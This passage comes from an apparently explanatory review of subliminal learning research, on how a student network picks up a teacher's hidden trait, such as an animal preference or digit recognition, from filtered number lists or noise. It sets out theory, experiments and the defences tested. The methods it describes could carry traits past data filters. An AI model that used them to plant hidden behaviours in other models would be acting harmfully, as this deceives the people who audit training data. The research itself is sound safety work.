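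The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the effect. It only requires an inner product of zero or more, so the student could move almost at right angles to the teacher. Before seeing any experiments, one might have expected that from training on numbers. The theorem gives no reason to predict an effect as large as the one in GPT-4.1. It is consistent with the failure of Nief and colleagues to pass a preference for dolphins between copies of one Qwen model, because the pull toward the teacher may have been present but too weak to change the answers.

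For given step sizes, the size of the inner product depends on |JD|², averaged over the training inputs. Doubling the weight change D doubles the shift in the teacher's outputs and so quadruples the inner product, as long as the approximation holds. Changing the inputs changes J, and therefore the share of D that affects the outputs. Experimenters could measure both the size of D and this share before training a student, and with a shared start they would know which sign to expect for the inner product.

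### Beyond one small step

The calculation is exact only in the limit of small changes and uses the Jacobian at θ₀, but teachers and students in the experiments take many steps. After its first step, the student has different parameters and a slightly different Jacobian, so the proof no longer applies. From then on, the student is more like one that started from a different point very close to θ₀.

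A teacher can also move too far from the shared start. Zhang and Chen varied the teacher's learning rate over a fixed number of training epochs, and had students match extra outputs that the teacher had not trained directly. As the teacher's weights moved farther from the start, the students at first did better, because the teacher had learned more and its outputs had shifted more, but beyond a certain distance they did worse. Zhang and Chen attribute this decline to changes in the Jacobian along the way, which mean that many different weight changes can reproduce the teacher's outputs, and the student may find one that does not produce the hidden behaviour.

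The relation between the trait and the teacher's training is more complicated than the one-step formula implies. Longer or more aggressive fine-tuning may strengthen the teacher's preference but make it harder for a student to recover, even when both started from the same base model.

Li and colleagues tried to extend the argument to many steps by splitting each change in the student's task outputs into three parts. The first keeps the form of a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, so at every step it pushes in the direction the one-step argument predicts. The second comes from the drift of the Jacobian and the third from the teacher's training on other examples, and both can push either way. Li and colleagues argue that over a long run the unpredictable parts average out while the steady part accumulates. This is a plausible assumption about the errors, but they don't prove it. If the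 drift consistently pushed in one direction, it would accumulate too.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover a full training run, whose behaviour has to be tested by experiment. Kitkana and Arora found that the two gradients, which are easy to compute in the small image classifier, stayed weakly aligned on most steps.

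## The image classifier that learns digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced subliminal learning in a small image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits although it trained only on random noise, without any digits or labels. Several groups have since used this classifier to test whether the pull toward the teacher lasts for a whole training run.

### The experiment

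The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the network's answer is whichever of them is largest. The other three are the auxiliary outputs, which stand for nothing. In total the network has about 270,000 weights. The experiment runs as follows:

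1. The teacher and student start as identical copies with random weights.
2. The teacher trains on labelled digits, with a loss that depends only on its ten digit outputs.
3. The researchers feed random noise images to the teacher and record its three auxiliary outputs.
4. The student trains to reproduce those auxiliary outputs on the same noise.
5. The researchers show the student real digits and read its answers from its digit outputs.

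The weights from the teacher's last hidden layer to its three auxiliary outputs keep their random starting values, because they do not affect the digit loss. The auxiliary outputs still change, because they are computed from hidden layers that learn to tell digits apart. To match these outputs, the student has to change its own hidden layers, while the weights leading to its digit outputs stay the same.

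Guessing would get about 10% of the test digits right. Blank and colleagues report that the student in the original experiment got over 50% right. The DAIR.AI Academy's *Subliminal Learning* adds that this happened only when the teacher and student had the same initialization.

In their summary, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues compare the experiment with an older one by Hinton and colleagues, in which a student learned to recognise 3s from a teacher's outputs on other digits. Unlike that student, the one in the new experiment trained on neither handwriting nor the outputs that stand for digits.

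A shared start also helps explain why the student's outputs match the right digits, even though neither the noise nor the auxiliary outputs indicate which output stands for which digit. The teacher began with particular random weights on each digit output, and training shaped its hidden layers so that the output for 7 would respond to 7s. A student with the same random weights on its output for 7 can use similar hidden layers to respond to 7s.

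Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested whether students learn their teacher's particular labelling or a general ability to recognize digits. Teachers were trained on scrambled labels, for example with every digit's label shifted by one. The students reproduced the scrambled labelling, which showed that they had learned it from their teacher. Students whose starting weights differed from their teacher's scored at chance.

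In the comparison mentioned in the previous section, Li and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs, and a teacher with 96.4% accuracy. They also froze parts of the student to find out where the learning took place.

| Student | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| Teacher's starting weights, all weights free to change | 75.16% |
| Teacher's starting weights, only the hidden layer free to change | 73.11% |
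| Teacher's starting weights, only the auxiliary output weights free to change | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |

Training only the auxiliary output weights didn't change the accuracy, because the digit outputs don't depend on those weights. Nearly all of the gain came from changes to the hidden layer. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures, but the gap between shared and different starting weights is so wide that chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison changes every layer's starting weights at once, so it doesn't show which layers have to match. Later experiments test this by re-randomizing single layers.

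### Weak alignment over hundreds of steps

Kitkana and Arora repeated the original experiment with 100 random seeds. The students' accuracy averaged 55.28% but ranged from 26% to 76%. Every student shared its teacher's initialization, so the theorem applied equally to all of them at the first step. How much they learned still depended heavily on the particular random weights and noise.

At each step, the researchers calculated the gradient of the student's loss on noise and the gradient of its loss on 10,000 digit images it never trained on. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a small step that helps the student match the auxiliary outputs also makes it better at classifying digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the mean cosine was only 0.0075, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.6 degrees, so the gradients were nearly at right angles on average.

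Such a small cosine can be enough because its effects accumulate over many steps, while the random variation largely cancels. With 60,000 noise images in batches of 1,024, five passes through the data take about 290 steps. If each step's cosine were an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.0075 and a standard deviation of 0.0097, 78% of the draws would be positive. Over 290 steps, the means would add up to 2.2, while the random variation would typically add up to only about 0.17.

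A total of 2.2 means that, to first order, the whole run would lower the digit loss about as much as two steps of the same length taken directly on digits. Small, consistent shifts can change many answers because an untrained network's ten digit outputs are close together, and accuracy depends only on which is largest. The calculation is rough, partly because Kitkana and Arora found that the alignment was stronger early in training, when the student also learned fastest. They also used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the change to each weight, so the student did not move exactly along the gradient.

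To test whether the alignment caused the learning, they trained students while subtracting the component of each student's gradient that lay along the digit gradient whenever the two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction. Mean accuracy fell to 10.14%, which is chance, although the students learned to match the auxiliary outputs just as well as before.

The subtraction barely slows the student's progress on its own task because the removed component is so small. To first order, it multiplies the progress on each step by 1 minus the square of the cosine. At a cosine of 0.0075, this reduces progress by less than 0.01% but removes everything the student would have learned about digits from that step. The difference is so small that someone watching only the training loss could not tell which students were learning digits.

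The test was somewhat harsher than removing the component every time, because Kitkana and Arora subtracted it only when it would have helped with digits and left it in when it would have hurt. This may be part of why their students' loss on digits rose during training. Removing the component in both cases would give a cleaner estimate of how much a student can learn without any first-order push. The result is still good evidence that the push matters, because a student that learned digits in some other way should have kept part of its accuracy.

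They also tried liminal training, a proposed defence that penalises the student for departing from its original auxiliary outputs. The penalty is strongest in the first pass through the data and then fades to zero. It reduced the alignment early on, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. Most of the learning still occurred, and accuracy reached 48.97%.

### From a digit to the noise and back

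Li and colleagues explain the experiment by following the effect of a single digit image through both networks. In −MMᵀg, their formula for the change in the student's digit outputs, g represents the teacher's error on the digit and M is a product of three matrices:

M = VKUᵀ

V holds the weights from the last hidden layer to the digit outputs, and U holds those from the same layer to the auxiliary outputs. K is a kernel, a table that describes how a training step on a noise image changes the hidden layer's response to a digit image. If K is zero, training on the noise has no first-order effect on that response.

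Written out in full, the change is proportional to

−VKUᵀ · UKᵀVᵀg

The right-hand half, UKᵀVᵀg, describes the teacher. The teacher's error on the digit passes back through V to the hidden layer, K carries the resulting change over to the noise image, and U turns it into a shift in the auxiliary outputs. The left-hand half describes the student, where that shift passes through the same stages in reverse and changes the digit outputs.

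When the teacher and student start from the same weights, they have the same V, K and U, so one half of the product MMᵀ is the transpose of the other. This makes MMᵀ positive semi-definite, meaning it is symmetric and never reverses a direction. The teacher's correction to its digit outputs therefore reaches the student's digit outputs weakened and distorted but not reversed.

#### More auxiliary outputs

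The middle of the chain is UᵀU. In the original experiment it is a 256 × 256 matrix, but its rank is at most three because there are only three auxiliary outputs. For any one noise image, the student therefore receives only a three-dimensional projection of a change that may involve all 256 hidden units. Adding outputs preserves more of that change. With very many random outputs, UᵀU is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and almost no information about the change is lost.

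In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steeply with the number of auxiliary outputs and levelled off between five and ten outputs. The hidden layer had 100 units, so a student apparently needs to recover only a few directions to recognise most digits. Even with more outputs, accuracy stopped at about 83%, well short of the teacher's.

zroe1, in *zroe1's shortform*, a forum note that its author calls speculative, offers a similar picture. In a student trained on auxiliary outputs, the number of directions in the final hidden layer that stood out from the untrained network was roughly equal to the number of outputs. A student with three auxiliary outputs, on this view, learns about three of its teacher's directions and can use them because it started with the same digit output weights.

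A student can still learn from very few outputs if it trains on enough noise images. Brockers and colleagues reached about 83% accuracy with a single auxiliary output by using a very large number of images. The formula above covers only one noise image. Different images activate different hidden units, so even one output can reveal a different part of the teacher's change each time, and the student can accumulate these parts over many images. When they allowed only 1,000 noise images per pass, adding outputs raised accuracy to no more than about 29%. The student needs enough output values in total, and extra outputs can only partly make up for a shortage of images.

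#### Why noise works better than digits

Surprisingly, Li and colleagues found that a student trained only on the auxiliary outputs learned the most about digits from noise, whether they drew the pixel values from a uniform or a normal distribution. Transfer was weaker with real MNIST images, and it was weaker still or failed with images that had shuffled pixels or a single constant value.

They explain this through K. Noise varies every pixel independently, so a large set of noise images makes the hidden layers respond in every direction they can. Digit images resemble one another, with dark borders and connected strokes, so they produce responses in far fewer directions. Li and colleagues go further and suggest that K is close to zero in important directions for real images. The wider coverage of directions seems the better part of the explanation. A digit image should have more in common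 with other digit images than random noise does, so the advantage of noise seems to be its variety.

Madl's experiments support this reading. He compared 54 kinds of noise and, before training each student, calculated the cosine between its first update and the teacher's total change in weights. This measure, which he calls coverage, predicted the student's final accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.95, while the size of the update did not predict it. Noise that brightened or darkened all the pixels together produced large updates but little transfer, because much of the change in the student's weights was unrelated to digits. The background that real digit images share may limit transfer for the same reason.

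Madl then mixed two kinds of noise in varying proportions while keeping their overall strength constant. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. These coverage values are cosines between the first update and everything the teacher learned, so they measure something different from Kitkana and Arora's cosines. They are similarly small, though, and still make a large difference. In another test, students trained on noise with only fine detail reached 82.5% accuracy, close to the 81.5% that coverage predicted. Madl had expected little transfer because digits look smooth, but digits have sharp edges, and the teacher had evidently learned to use fine detail.

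#### What survives many steps

For longer runs, Li and colleagues rely on the previous section's argument that a steady part of the push accumulates while the unpredictable parts average out. They tracked how each update affected the digit outputs over 1,500 steps. For the student that started from the same weights as the teacher, the effect was noisy but usually in the right direction.

The inner product was not positive on 22% of Kitkana and Arora's steps, so the unpredictable parts must often have outweighed the steady one, although the steady one outweighed them over the whole run.

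### When the teacher moves too far

Zhang and Chen found that, beyond a certain point, their students did worse as the teachers moved farther from their starting point. Their explanation is that the steady part is useful only while the teacher's auxiliary outputs still indicate which direction the teacher moved. Their network had one hidden layer of 128 units and six auxiliary outputs, and each teacher made three passes through 5,000 digits.

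They blame changes in the Jacobian, and Madl measured an early sign of these changes. When the teacher had moved only a little, the student's first update had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update predicted from the starting Jacobian. When the teacher had moved farther, the similarity fell to 0.87.

Distance in weight space is not by itself a reliable measure of the problem. Zhang and Chen's wider networks also moved farther during training, mainly because they had more weights, yet their students stayed close to their teachers' accuracy. Transfer depends on how much the network's behaviour around its starting weights has changed during training, and no one has found a fixed distance at which transfer stops.

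A student can also lose its connection to the teacher through its own training. Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer of both networks while keeping their starting weights identical. Teachers remained accurate, but beyond a certain width the students' accuracy collapsed. This happened mainly because the students' auxiliary output weights drifted from their starting values, so they no longer mapped the hidden layer to outputs in the same way as the teachers' weights. When the researchers froze those weights, the students' accuracy declined much more slowly.

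A failed transfer is weak evidence that two networks started from different weights. Transfer can also fail between networks that started from the same weights, if the teacher has moved too far from them or the student has drifted.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

The classifier experiment rules out the possibility that meaningful hints survived the filter, which is hard to exclude for language models. The noise images don't come from the teacher, and the auxiliary outputs have no meaning. So a network can acquire an ability from data that contains no description of it. The experiment also separates the effect of shared starting weights from that of shared architecture. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 differ in both, but the classifiers that failed to learn had the same architecture as their teachers and differed only in their random starting weights.

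The basic experiment cannot separate the effect of a shared random start from that of a shared checkpoint, because these networks have no pretraining and the two are the same thing. Madl found that coverage still predicted transfer when the teacher and student started from an already trained classifier, which makes the result somewhat more relevant to fine-tuning. But the basic experiment does not include a teacher and student that share random weights and then go through different pretraining.

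Language models also have no separate auxiliary outputs, unlike the classifier. The numbers and the word "owl" come from the same vocabulary. Brockers and colleagues suggest treating the number tokens as the auxiliary outputs and the animal names as the digit outputs, since both depend on the same hidden layers. They expect their results to extend to language models this way but did not test it.

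Li and colleagues argue that a language model has no shortage of outputs, because its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens or more is much larger than its hidden layers. This is true in soft-label distillation, where the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, but a student that trains on number lists gets only one chosen token at a time, nearly always a number. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) examines this difference for a trait added to the teacher as a known steering vector, a direction in its internal activations. Chosen tokens give a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities. Training on the probabilities themselves removes the noise and lets the student recover the direction. The classifier's student has the easier task because it trains on the exact values of its teacher's outputs.

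The closest parallel in a language model is the experiment, described earlier, in which Dubiński and colleagues trained a student from a Qwen teacher. The student learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, but only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities. The researchers removed digits and task-related words even from the list of possible next tokens. The student's predictions still explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 27% for the best linear formula fitted to real examples, so it had learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour. The effect was weaker with two other random networks. Since the teacher's text alone was not enough, the digit classifier may be a better model of soft-label distillation than of the number-list experiments.

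Li and colleagues also tested their explanation in Qwen2.5-7B, using a teacher with a preference for cats. Students named cats in 90.8% of answers after training on the teacher's number lists, in 63.1% after training on its replies to random words, and in 34.3% after training on its answers to medical questions. They take this to suggest that varied inputs work better in language models too. But the medical data came from only 30 different questions, so the students may have learned less because the data was repetitive. The replies to random words were in English, and the filter removed only those that named cats, so ordinary hints about cats may have remained.

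More fundamentally, the kernel argument traces how a change in the teacher's weights affects the student. The cat teacher was the base model with a system prompt, so its weights had not changed. A prompt may affect the model's outputs much as a small change in weights would, but that is an additional assumption.

Blank and colleagues found two further signs that the classifier and language models may learn in different ways. In language models, they could trace most of the transferred preference to a single steering vector. The closest equivalent in a classifier is changing only its biases, the constants added to each unit, and students limited to such changes stayed near 10% accuracy. Plain gradient descent taught the classifier digits but did not pass on a preference for cats in their language model, even when they adjusted the learning rate so that the model fitted the training data about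 as well as it did with Adam.

The classifier's failure with different starting weights also doesn't show that transfer always fails between different language models, since Tang and colleagues found exceptions. Pretraining on human language may make language models similar enough for a preference to pass between them, whereas two classifiers with unrelated random weights have had no training that could make them similar.

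## The view that the signal is written in directions peculiar to each model

Blank and colleagues argue that a student trained on number lists learns to act as if someone were adding one fixed vector to its activations. The vector changes both the student's favourite animal and its choice of numbers, but its effect on numbers is specific to the model it came from, so a different model would be unable to recover the animal from the numbers.

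### A system prompt that acts like a vector

For each token, a language model keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers steer a model by adding their own vector to this stream.

Blank and colleagues computed two vectors for each trait, mainly in the open chat models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it. Write h for the untrained model's activations on a number prompt x, usually read at the marker that opens the reply, and h′ for the trained student's. Then, averaging over many prompts,

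v_teacher = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

One vector is the shift that "You love cats" causes in the model while it is working with numbers. The other is the shift that training on the cat teacher's numbers causes when nobody mentions cats. The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily during training, but stayed near 0.1 for a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. After the researchers subtracted what the vectors for different traits had in common, each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's and was typically almost at right angles to the others.

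When the researchers removed v_teacher from a prompted teacher's activations while it generated numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait, although the prompt was still in place. When they instead steered a model with v_teacher and gave it no trait prompt, its numbers did pass on the trait. Adding v_student to the untrained student produced much of the preference, and resetting the trained student's activations along v_student to their original level removed more than half of it. The researchers picked layers and strengths separately for each experiment, so the sign of these effects is more reliable than their size.

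The same pattern appeared with code and paraphrased text, and with a teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about its favourite animal. That teacher's students named cats only 19.2% of the time, but removing v_student still cut the preference by over 80%.

Two other groups found similar vectors. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) made teachers by steering alone, in four open models. The students' activations shifted along the teacher's vector, most strongly around the layers where the researchers had applied it. The shift generally reversed when the researchers subtracted the vector instead. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL students on numbers from prompted teachers. Qwen3-VL handles text and images. They averaged each student's change in activations over ordinary text tokens and added that constant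 to the original model. This moved the model's representations of unrelated pictures toward the teacher's trait, about twice as far as training had moved the student's.

The vector may represent something closer to "cats" than to "liking cats". In Amjith and colleagues' tests, students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the untrained model. Sentiment did matter for the colour crimson, which students of a crimson-hating teacher rarely chose.

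The account also gives a reason why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen was strongest for those whose vectors could directly change the untrained model's answers (a correlation of 0.75). Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no such effect, and no preference for these animals passed to a student.

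### Why the vector should fail in a different model

A vector for cats might make a model mention whiskers more often, as it would in almost any model, and also write 713 slightly more often, an effect peculiar to that model. Filtering the output to leave only numbers removes the mentions of whiskers but not the extra 713s. A student with the same base model can reproduce the extra 713s by learning the same vector, which also gives it a preference for cats. In a different model, writing 713 more often may require a change unrelated to cats.

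Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors. Students trained on the resulting numbers learned those vectors too, but acquired no recognisable trait. Number lists can evidently transmit a direction whether or not it has a particular meaning.

#### Scoring another model's numbers

The test of the cross-model part of the argument used vectors for four animals and six emotions, extracted separately from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from another developer. Each model then scored text written by a teacher with the trait, first without steering and then while steered with its own vector for that trait. If the vector has the same effects in both models, steering should make the other model's text easier to predict.

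Steering reliably made text from the same model easier to predict. It helped less across models, and OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. This fits the idea that the effects on numbers are peculiar to each model.

The other half of the idea, that a vector's ordinary, meaningful effects are common to most models, found less support. OLMo's vectors also had no effect on how well it predicted Qwen's unfiltered text, where references to cats or happiness should have helped. The test also lacks a baseline. Qwen's numbers differ from OLMo's even when neither model has a trait, so an OLMo vector could raise the loss on Qwen's numbers for reasons unrelated to the trait. Scoring Qwen's neutral numbers in the same way and subtracting the result would have separated the trait's effect from these other differences.

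#### Training on another model's numbers

In the full training test, which is more direct, the researchers trained each model on the other's filtered numbers for three animals. They also trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the 7B teacher's cat numbers. The table gives the share of answers that named the teacher's animal.

| Teacher | Student | Animal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
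| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Cat | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| OLMo | Qwen2.5-7B | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen2.5-7B | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen2.5-7B | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo | Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cat | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cat | 17.7% | 18.2% |
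| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Cat | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Cat | 1.4% | 2.1% |

No mixed pair comes near the 66-point rise within Qwen2.5-7B. The failures between different sizes of Qwen2.5 are especially informative because these models have the same maker and split numbers into tokens in the same way, so tokenization can't explain them as it could have explained the failures between GPT and Qwen.

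Small effects are harder to interpret, because the comparison is with the untrained student and not with a control student. Training on OLMo's tiger numbers cut Qwen's answers of "tiger" from 8.4% to 2.6%, and presumably a liking for tigers did not cause that. Training on any numbers from another model can evidently move these rates by several points. A fall of that size could hide a transferred preference worth two or three points, and OLMo's small rise for dogs might not be a transferred preference at all.

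#### Two models from one family

Blank and colleagues repeated the scoring test with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version that reasons at length before it answers. Both come from the same pretrained model but differ in their later training. This time steering helped in every combination. Instruct's vectors reduced its loss on its own unfiltered text by 61.3% and on Think's by 57.3%. The benefit was smaller on the other version's numbers.

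This resembles the case of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which also probably share an ancestor and did pass on preferences. Later training seems to leave many of the model-specific links between traits and numbers intact. But the researchers did not train Think on Instruct's numbers or the reverse, so they have shown only that the links overlap, not that they overlap enough for a student to acquire a preference.

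### Which numbers carry the trait

A vector describes what happens inside the models. Other researchers have looked for the signal in the lists themselves.

#### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that particular numbers are tied to particular animals in a model's output layer. That layer has a vector for every token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final activations. Since there are tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, the vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, and the vectors of some unrelated tokens point partly in the same direction.

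If u_owl and u_087 are two such vectors for the tokens "owl" and "087", adding either vector to the activations raises the other token's logit by u_owl · u_087. A teacher that favors owls would therefore write 087 slightly too often, and a student that learned to write 087 more often would shift toward favoring owls.

The researchers tested the link between numbers and animals without any training. When told in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, Qwen2.5-7B named cats as its favourite animal 90% of the time, up from 1%. For most animals, the numbers linked to an animal also appeared more often in its training lists than in other animals' lists. When the researchers stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from using tokens with a probability below 5%, transfer of a liking for owls fell from 60% to about 28% of answers. Rare tokens therefore seem to matter, but removing them did not eliminate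 the transfer.

Such links would differ between models, since each has its own output vectors. But entanglement has problems as a full explanation. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer survived when they left entangled tokens out of the training data, as Blank and colleagues report. A student with a transferred liking for cats also never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, which is odd if training has only made the word more probable.

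Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured how well the similarity of output vectors predicts the effect of number prompts. The average correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70B version. Two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits, showed no positive relationship. Because these experiments tested prompting, they are only indirect evidence about what a student learns in training.

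#### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues instead locate the signal in a few tokens, which they call divergence tokens. At most points in a list, teachers with different favourite animals would write the same next token. Divergence tokens occur where several continuations are about equally likely and the trait determines which one is written, so that an owl teacher writes one number and a cat teacher another. According to Amjith and colleagues, transfer mostly disappeared when they excluded these tokens from the student's loss.

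Divergence tokens also suggest why a different model would learn little. Two models will have near-ties between possible next tokens at different points in a list, and even where both have one, a preference for owls may not favor the same token in each. But divergence tokens only show where the signal is, not why a student that copies them would come to prefer owls, which the steering vector is meant to explain.

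The location of the signal varies between models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher's lists began with each number, then made new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on earlier numbers. The new lists kept 40–92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models with a billion weights. In earlier work on chat models, similar changes removed most of the effect.

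#### Random numbers with no teacher

Long and Paulo used no teacher model. They paired nearly 20,000 number prompts with uniformly random replies and estimated how much training on each number in the replies would push Llama-3.2-1B toward a chosen animal. The estimate is the dot product of two gradients, one for the number and one for the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same replies, but excluded from the loss the numbers estimated to push it most strongly away from the animal.

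Leaving out 27% of the numbers in this way raised the rate at which the model named elephants from 17% to 80%, and the rate for cats from 2% to 54%. Leaving out the same share at random had little effect. The full set already contained numbers that pushed the model towards elephants, but other numbers cancelled their effect.

They also left out each tenth of the ranking in turn. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they left out the most favourable tenth to 50% when they left out the least favourable. In this setting, the signal is spread over many numbers.

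The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models trained by the same recipe with a different random seed or a different order of data. Since the lists came from a random-number generator rather than a teacher, the differences must lie in how each student responds. The links between elephants and certain numbers are probably not ordinary associations, since two models trained on the same text in a different order would be expected to share those. The result also suggests that a common random start is not enough to fix these links, because they still depend on the course of pretraining. Some overlap could remain, however, and a little may be enough for weak transfer.

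### A test with added noise

If the links are accidental, adding more of them to a model might strengthen the effect. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The noise was 10% as large as the spread of each weight matrix in Gemma and 15% in Llama, which was about the most they could add with the models still following instructions. The teacher and student were copies of the same noisy model.

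They reasoned that noise should mask associations the model had learned from text, which would weaken transfer if it relied on them. But with noise, the students' preferences shifted 1.9 times as much as without it in Gemma and 1.3 times as much in Llama, averaged over ten draws of the noise.

The result counts against learned associations, but noise has other effects on a model, and it might make answers to questions about favourite animals easier to change by any kind of training. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they ran only one version of the test. Giving the teacher and the student different noise would better test why a shared base model matters. The two would then share everything they had learned and differ only in accidental structure. If that structure carries the trait, transfer should weaken as the noise grows.

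### Where one vector is not enough

Hadley and Gultepe agree that the signal is peculiar to each model but dispute that students of prompted teachers learn a steering vector. Students of steered teachers did learn one, with a sharp peak at the layer where the teacher had been steered. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, even when their preference was just as strong. Training a single vector on a prompted teacher's numbers, with the model's weights frozen, did not produce the preference either.

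Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Hadley and Gultepe looked for a cat vector obtained by asking the model to talk about cats, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift that the trait prompt caused on number prompts. A student could learn that shift without it looking much like the cat vector. The failure to train a vector is harder to explain. However, that vector acted at one layer, and in Qwen, Blank and colleagues had to add v_student at every layer to get their result. A prompt changes the activations at all layers, and adding a vector at one layer may be too crude an approximation.

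A single vector also captures some traits badly, because the students learn something more flexible than a constant addition to the model's activations. In their experiment with a small random neural network, Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the task and added it at one layer of the untrained model. On inputs like those in training, it did as well as the student, explaining 39% of the variation in the correct outputs against the student's 38%. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's figure fell to 11%, while the student's fell less, to 29%. On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8% and the best student 59.8%. When the count was higher than any in training, the vector got no answers right and the student got 11.1% right.

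Even for simple preferences, the link between steering and transfer may be less informative than it looks. Tang and colleagues found the same correlation in Pythia-160M, but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of each teacher's preference. Traits that are easy to induce by steering may transfer well mostly because they produce strongly biased teachers.

There is good evidence that a vector explains much of a preference in Qwen. The most convincing evidence comes from removing the vector from the teacher, because this doesn't change how the student trains. Blank and colleagues don't claim that a vector explains everything a student learns.

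### The theorem at the level of activations

For a steered teacher, the vector account and the one-step theorem are the same argument. Adding a vector v at some layer is equivalent to giving that layer extra constants b and changing them from 0 to v. These constants are effectively weights, so the theorem's derivation applies with v in place of the teacher's weight change D. If a student can change only b, the inner product of its step with v is a|J_b v|², where J_b is the part of the Jacobian for those constants. This can't be negative for any v, so a student should learn a random vector as readily as a meaningful one.

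This is an idealisation, because an actual student changes its weights through LoRA rather than adjusting a set of constants. But Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA training on several tasks had much the same effect as adding one constant vector. Blank and colleagues also measured the push directly and found that the gradient at the activations pointed slightly more along v_teacher for a cat teacher's numbers than for neutral ones. In their experiments, however, plain gradient descent failed to turn that push into a preference.

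The vector account also gives a reason to apply the theorem to prompted teachers, whose weights have not changed. If a prompt acts much like a vector, and adding a vector is a change in constants, then a prompted teacher is approximately a teacher with slightly different weights. The approximation is only partial, since adding v_teacher at a single position in the prompt closed 32% of the gap between how well Qwen predicted a cat teacher's numbers with and without the cat prompt.

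The two accounts complement each other. The theorem applies to any small change of weights, including changes that no constant vector can reproduce, such as those in the digit classifier. The vector account is narrower, but it explains what the student acquires along with the numbers, and why that would be a liking for cats rather than some other part of the teacher's behaviour.

The vector account makes the transfer condition derived earlier easier to test for models with different weights. Before training a student, researchers could check whether adding the student's own cat vector changes its numbers in much the same way as the teacher's cat vector changed the teacher's numbers. They could do this with a version of the scoring test that corrects for the models' neutral numbers, which would also give "behaviourally matched" a definite meaning.

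Two models can meet the condition without having the same weights, or even the same number of weights. Unrelated models rarely seem to meet it for number lists, but two models with quite different hidden layers could if their traits and numbers were linked in the same way. According to Zur and colleagues, those links lie entirely in the output layer.

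## The view that only the output layers need to match

If the links between numbers and animals lie in the output layer, two models may need to match only there. Brockers and colleagues reached a similar view in May 2026 by studying the digit classifier. They argue that subliminal learning does not require a closely matched initialization if the teacher and student have compatible output layers. In their most favourable experiment, students whose hidden layers started from different random weights learned from noise alone to recognise digits as accurately as their teachers.

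### What the student has to recover

In the classifier, the auxiliary layer and the digit layer are the two sets of weights that turn the last hidden layer's activations into the auxiliary and digit outputs. The student's digit layer never changes. Brockers and colleagues give two conditions for success:

- The auxiliary layer must let the student recover the teacher's internal representation, meaning the activations of the teacher's last hidden layer.
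- The student's untrained digit layer must be able to read that representation.

A student can recover the teacher's representation without sharing the teacher's hidden layers. Suppose both networks have the same auxiliary weights, A, and the teacher's activations on a noise image are z, a list of 256 numbers. The student trains until its activations, z′, give the same auxiliary outputs, so Az′ = Az. If A has at least 256 independent outputs, the only solution is z′ = z, whatever weights the student uses to compute z′.

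With fewer than 256 auxiliary outputs, the match is partial. Ten outputs, for example, determine only ten of the 256 directions in which the activations can vary. The researchers estimate that the share of each digit's signal that survives is roughly the number of auxiliary outputs divided by 256, which is about 4% for ten outputs and 20% for fifty.

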